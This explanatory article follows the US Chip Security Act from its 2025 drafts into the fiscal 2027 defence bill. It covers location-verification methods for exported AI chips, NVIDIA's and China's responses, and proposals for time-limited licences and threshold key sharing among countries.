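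The requirement soon became looser. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text, extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording is broader because a chip can be secured by something outside it, such as a guard or an inspector.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that follows this approach. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner who says she has no legal training, quotes the main passages. The definition now gives examples, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), an exporter could comply through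 inspections, signals from the chips or company attestations (a firm's own statements about where its chips are, not reports signed by a device). Rehman notes that Commerce would choose among the methods.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the law takes effect | 1 year |
| Firms must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
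| Commerce must finish studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Must do so within 2 years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | May do so within 2 years of the study |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman wants Commerce to act well before these deadlines. She also objects to the word "periodic", because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Foster's story about Singapore supports her objection, because a single inspection there showed only where the chips were that day.

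One change made the bill stricter. The first version required a firm to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong. The March version requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. A firm would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if nobody knew where it had gone.

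A later version of the bill also addressed the fear of remote shutdown. Under a new clause, nothing in the law may be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the clause in its publication *The Chip Security Act* and says it explicitly forbids kill switches. But the quoted words only prevent the law from *requiring* one. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a different law.

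### The route into the defence bill

Supporters tried to attach the Act to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version of the 2027 bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text.

By November negotiators were considering three chip measures, including the Act. Lawmakers had become more interested in chip smuggling after news of a relationship between NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three measures the last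 approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The text came out on 8 December 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. These requirements draw on the language of the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), though the negotiators may have altered the committee's details. As of that date, the House had not voted on the final text, which would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

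The other two measures would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A ban makes smuggling more profitable, so it also makes tracking more useful.

The Chip Security Act has got much further than a compulsory Clipper would have. The main reason is probably that the Act applies to exports, so the companies that would have to prove where their chips are would be foreign and have no vote in US elections. Clipper would have exposed Americans' own phone calls. The Act also needs far fewer firms to comply, because only a handful of companies can design a leading AI chip, whereas anyone with a computer could write encryption software in 1993.

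### What a location check can show

A signal-based check relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. In Foster's version:

1. A trusted device at a known place in the data centre sends a random number to a GPU.
2. The GPU signs the number with the secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
3. The device checks the signature and how long the reply took.

Light travels about 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so a GPU that returns a signal within that time is at most 1.5 kilometres away, or roughly a mile. Foster thinks an iPhone could act as the trusted device, because it can find its position by satellite and is very hard to modify. It could check 100,000 GPUs in one second, at 10 microseconds each.

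The time limit is hard to meet because the chip also needs time to sign its reply. If signing took a millisecond and the check allowed for it, a reply would prove only that the chip was within about 150 kilometres. That is still precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country the chip is in. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China.

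A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. To fake a location, he would have to extract a chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. It is easier to disconnect the chips and let them fail the check. Foster acknowledged that a location check does not stop anyone from stealing a whole data centre's chips. The check shows that the chips are gone, but it does not stop them from working.

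Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared methods of tracking chips in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They judged the methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and preferred signals from chips, backed by physical inspections when something looks wrong. Signals did better than inventory software, inspections by video or post, and other ways of finding a chip's position. They also cost less than physical inspections in the long run as the number of chips grows.

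CSET judged that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has serious shortcomings that the researchers thought people had largely overlooked. They advised letting firms try different methods before the government settles on any. They also wanted an independent, government-certified body to run the servers, since a chip maker has little incentive to discover that its customers are smugglers.

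That advice partly supports the committee's flexible definition, at least for a trial period. But the options are far from equally reliable. A company attestation can be trusted only if the company is honest, and a smuggler will readily sign a false one.

### What the industry says

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, so the only evidence is the word of Foster, who is a sponsor of the bill.

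Still, the two statements are compatible. NVIDIA may be able to locate its chips even if smaller members of the association cannot, and a system that is easy to build may also be easy to fool. "Untested" was a fair criticism in March. Physics limits how far away a chip can be, but nobody had shown that a national tracking system would work against determined smugglers.

NVIDIA publicly objected mainly to shutdown mechanisms. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He cited Clipper as a warning and argued that a shutdown mechanism would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He distinguished such a mechanism from features such as find-my-phone, which are optional and under the user's control.

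Clipper is a good comparison for a kill switch but a poor one for a location check. Anyone who obtained both parts of a Clipper key could decrypt that chip's calls, and anyone who took control of a kill switch could stop other people's computers. Someone who took control of a location server would learn where chips are and could raise false alarms, but could not read the data on them. The software that answers the server's signals might contain exploitable faults, so it needs careful testing, but this risk is much smaller than that of a deliberate back door.

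In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. The company confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA went further, requiring new cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence to show where the chips are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). A new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board, and the company also plans on-site checks after delivery. NVIDIA says the software is running on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (AiSeek, *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan*, 2026), though a single leading AI developer can use several times that number.

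The timing suggests political pressure. The News International reported in *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026) that the announcement came days after Huang was reinstated as chief executive and shortly before he appeared before Congress. For the affected cloud companies, the software is no longer the kind of optional feature Reber had defended. NVIDIA can enforce the requirement by refusing future sales, though that threat would not deter a company set up to smuggle a single shipment.

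### China's response

Chinese officials reacted to the Chip Security Act long before it came to a vote. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in advanced chips, and that American experts had described NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

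The regulator published no evidence of one. But the suspicion was useful to China whether or not it was sincere, because the government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In the following weeks, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA told suppliers to stop work on it.

Sales of the H20 fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The summons cannot explain the whole fall, because the US had blocked the chip in April and allowed sales again only in July, and Chinese rivals were improving. NVIDIA blamed geopolitics and competition for the orders that never came. Still, the episode suggests that a manufacturer can lose sales over a proposal for hardware controls even if nobody has built the controls.

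American companies had predicted the same reaction from foreign buyers in the Clipper debate. But the comparison has limits, because the Chip Security Act's supporters are mostly happy for China to buy fewer American chips. They would have more reason to worry if buyers in India or the Gulf states reacted the same way. Beijing has continued to object, and in July 2026 it called the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

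### Foster's plan for licences shared between countries

Foster sees the location check as a first step. He also wants time-limited licences, a form of offline licensing, so that a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. The owner might renew a licence every six months. The scheme needs a trusted clock, which Foster believes NVIDIA's modules already contain. He was less sure about their start-up checks, because NVIDIA's public documents seemed to describe a debugging mode that bypasses them, and exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

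Foster also sees licence renewal as a regular opportunity for governments to enforce rules. If the operator of a large data centre stopped filing legally required reports, officials could raise the matter when its licences were next due for renewal.

Both of Clipper's escrow agents answered to the US president. Foster doubts that other democracies would accept a similar arrangement for their computers, and proposes dividing the licensing key among the countries that control essential steps in making AI chips. If six countries each held a part, any four could issue a licence.

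Clipper's method of splitting keys would not allow this, since it needs every part. A standard alternative, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose any two of three countries should be able to recover the number 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point lies on many lines, so it reveals nothing about where the right one crosses. For four countries out of six, the line becomes a cubic curve, which takes four points to fix. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders instead of ordinary numbers.)

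Under this arrangement, Washington could not license a chip or cut one off by itself, but any three countries together could block every renewal. Foster welcomes the negotiations this would force. He hopes international AI safety conferences would begin to matter once they set the conditions for a licence to run GPUs.

No such treaty exists, and the US has shown little sign of wanting to share control. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified licence before they could connect. This would mandate the kind of shutdown that supporters of the Chip Security Act have promised is not in that Act.

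### From reporting a location to refusing a program

The proposals differ greatly in what they would require of the chip itself:

| Duty | What the chip has to do | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or company attestation | Nothing | An option in the Chip Security Act |
| Location signal | Sign a random number quickly | An option in the Chip Security Act |
| Time-limited licence | Stop when the licence expires | Foster plans a bill |
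| Certificate for each AI model | Recognise AI models and refuse uncertified ones | Proposed in a forum post |
| Proof that each program is safe | Check a proof before running the program | Proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro |

Moving from a location signal to a licence would be fairly easy for engineers, because both need a secret key in the chip and a register of who should have the chip, and NVIDIA's chips already reject unsigned firmware. It would be a large political step, because the chip would begin to restrict what its owner can do. The Act's clause about kill switches shows that its supporters had to rule this out to answer their critics.

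Moving from checking a licence to deciding which programs a chip may run is hard in both respects. A licence check never has to examine what the chip is computing. The May 2025 bill came closest to controlling programs when it ordered a study of workload verification, but that would have led only to checks on the type of work. The later clause seems to prevent Commerce from using the Act to require a chip to refuse any work.

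Congress has required hardware controls before. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, makers of digital audio recorders had to include a circuit that allowed copies of an original recording but not copies of those copies. In 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings proposed requiring approved copy protection in practically every digital device, including personal computers. Technology companies fought the bill and it never passed. The recorder law succeeded with a simple rule for one type of product, whereas the Hollings bill would have affected everyone who made or used a computer.

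No legislature appears to have proposed that devices check proofs about the programs they run. Governments do already ask for proofs when they buy some secure products. The Common Criteria, an international standard that many of them use for these purchases, requires a formally verified design at its highest level. A laboratory examines the evidence once, before the sale, and the product does not check proofs itself.
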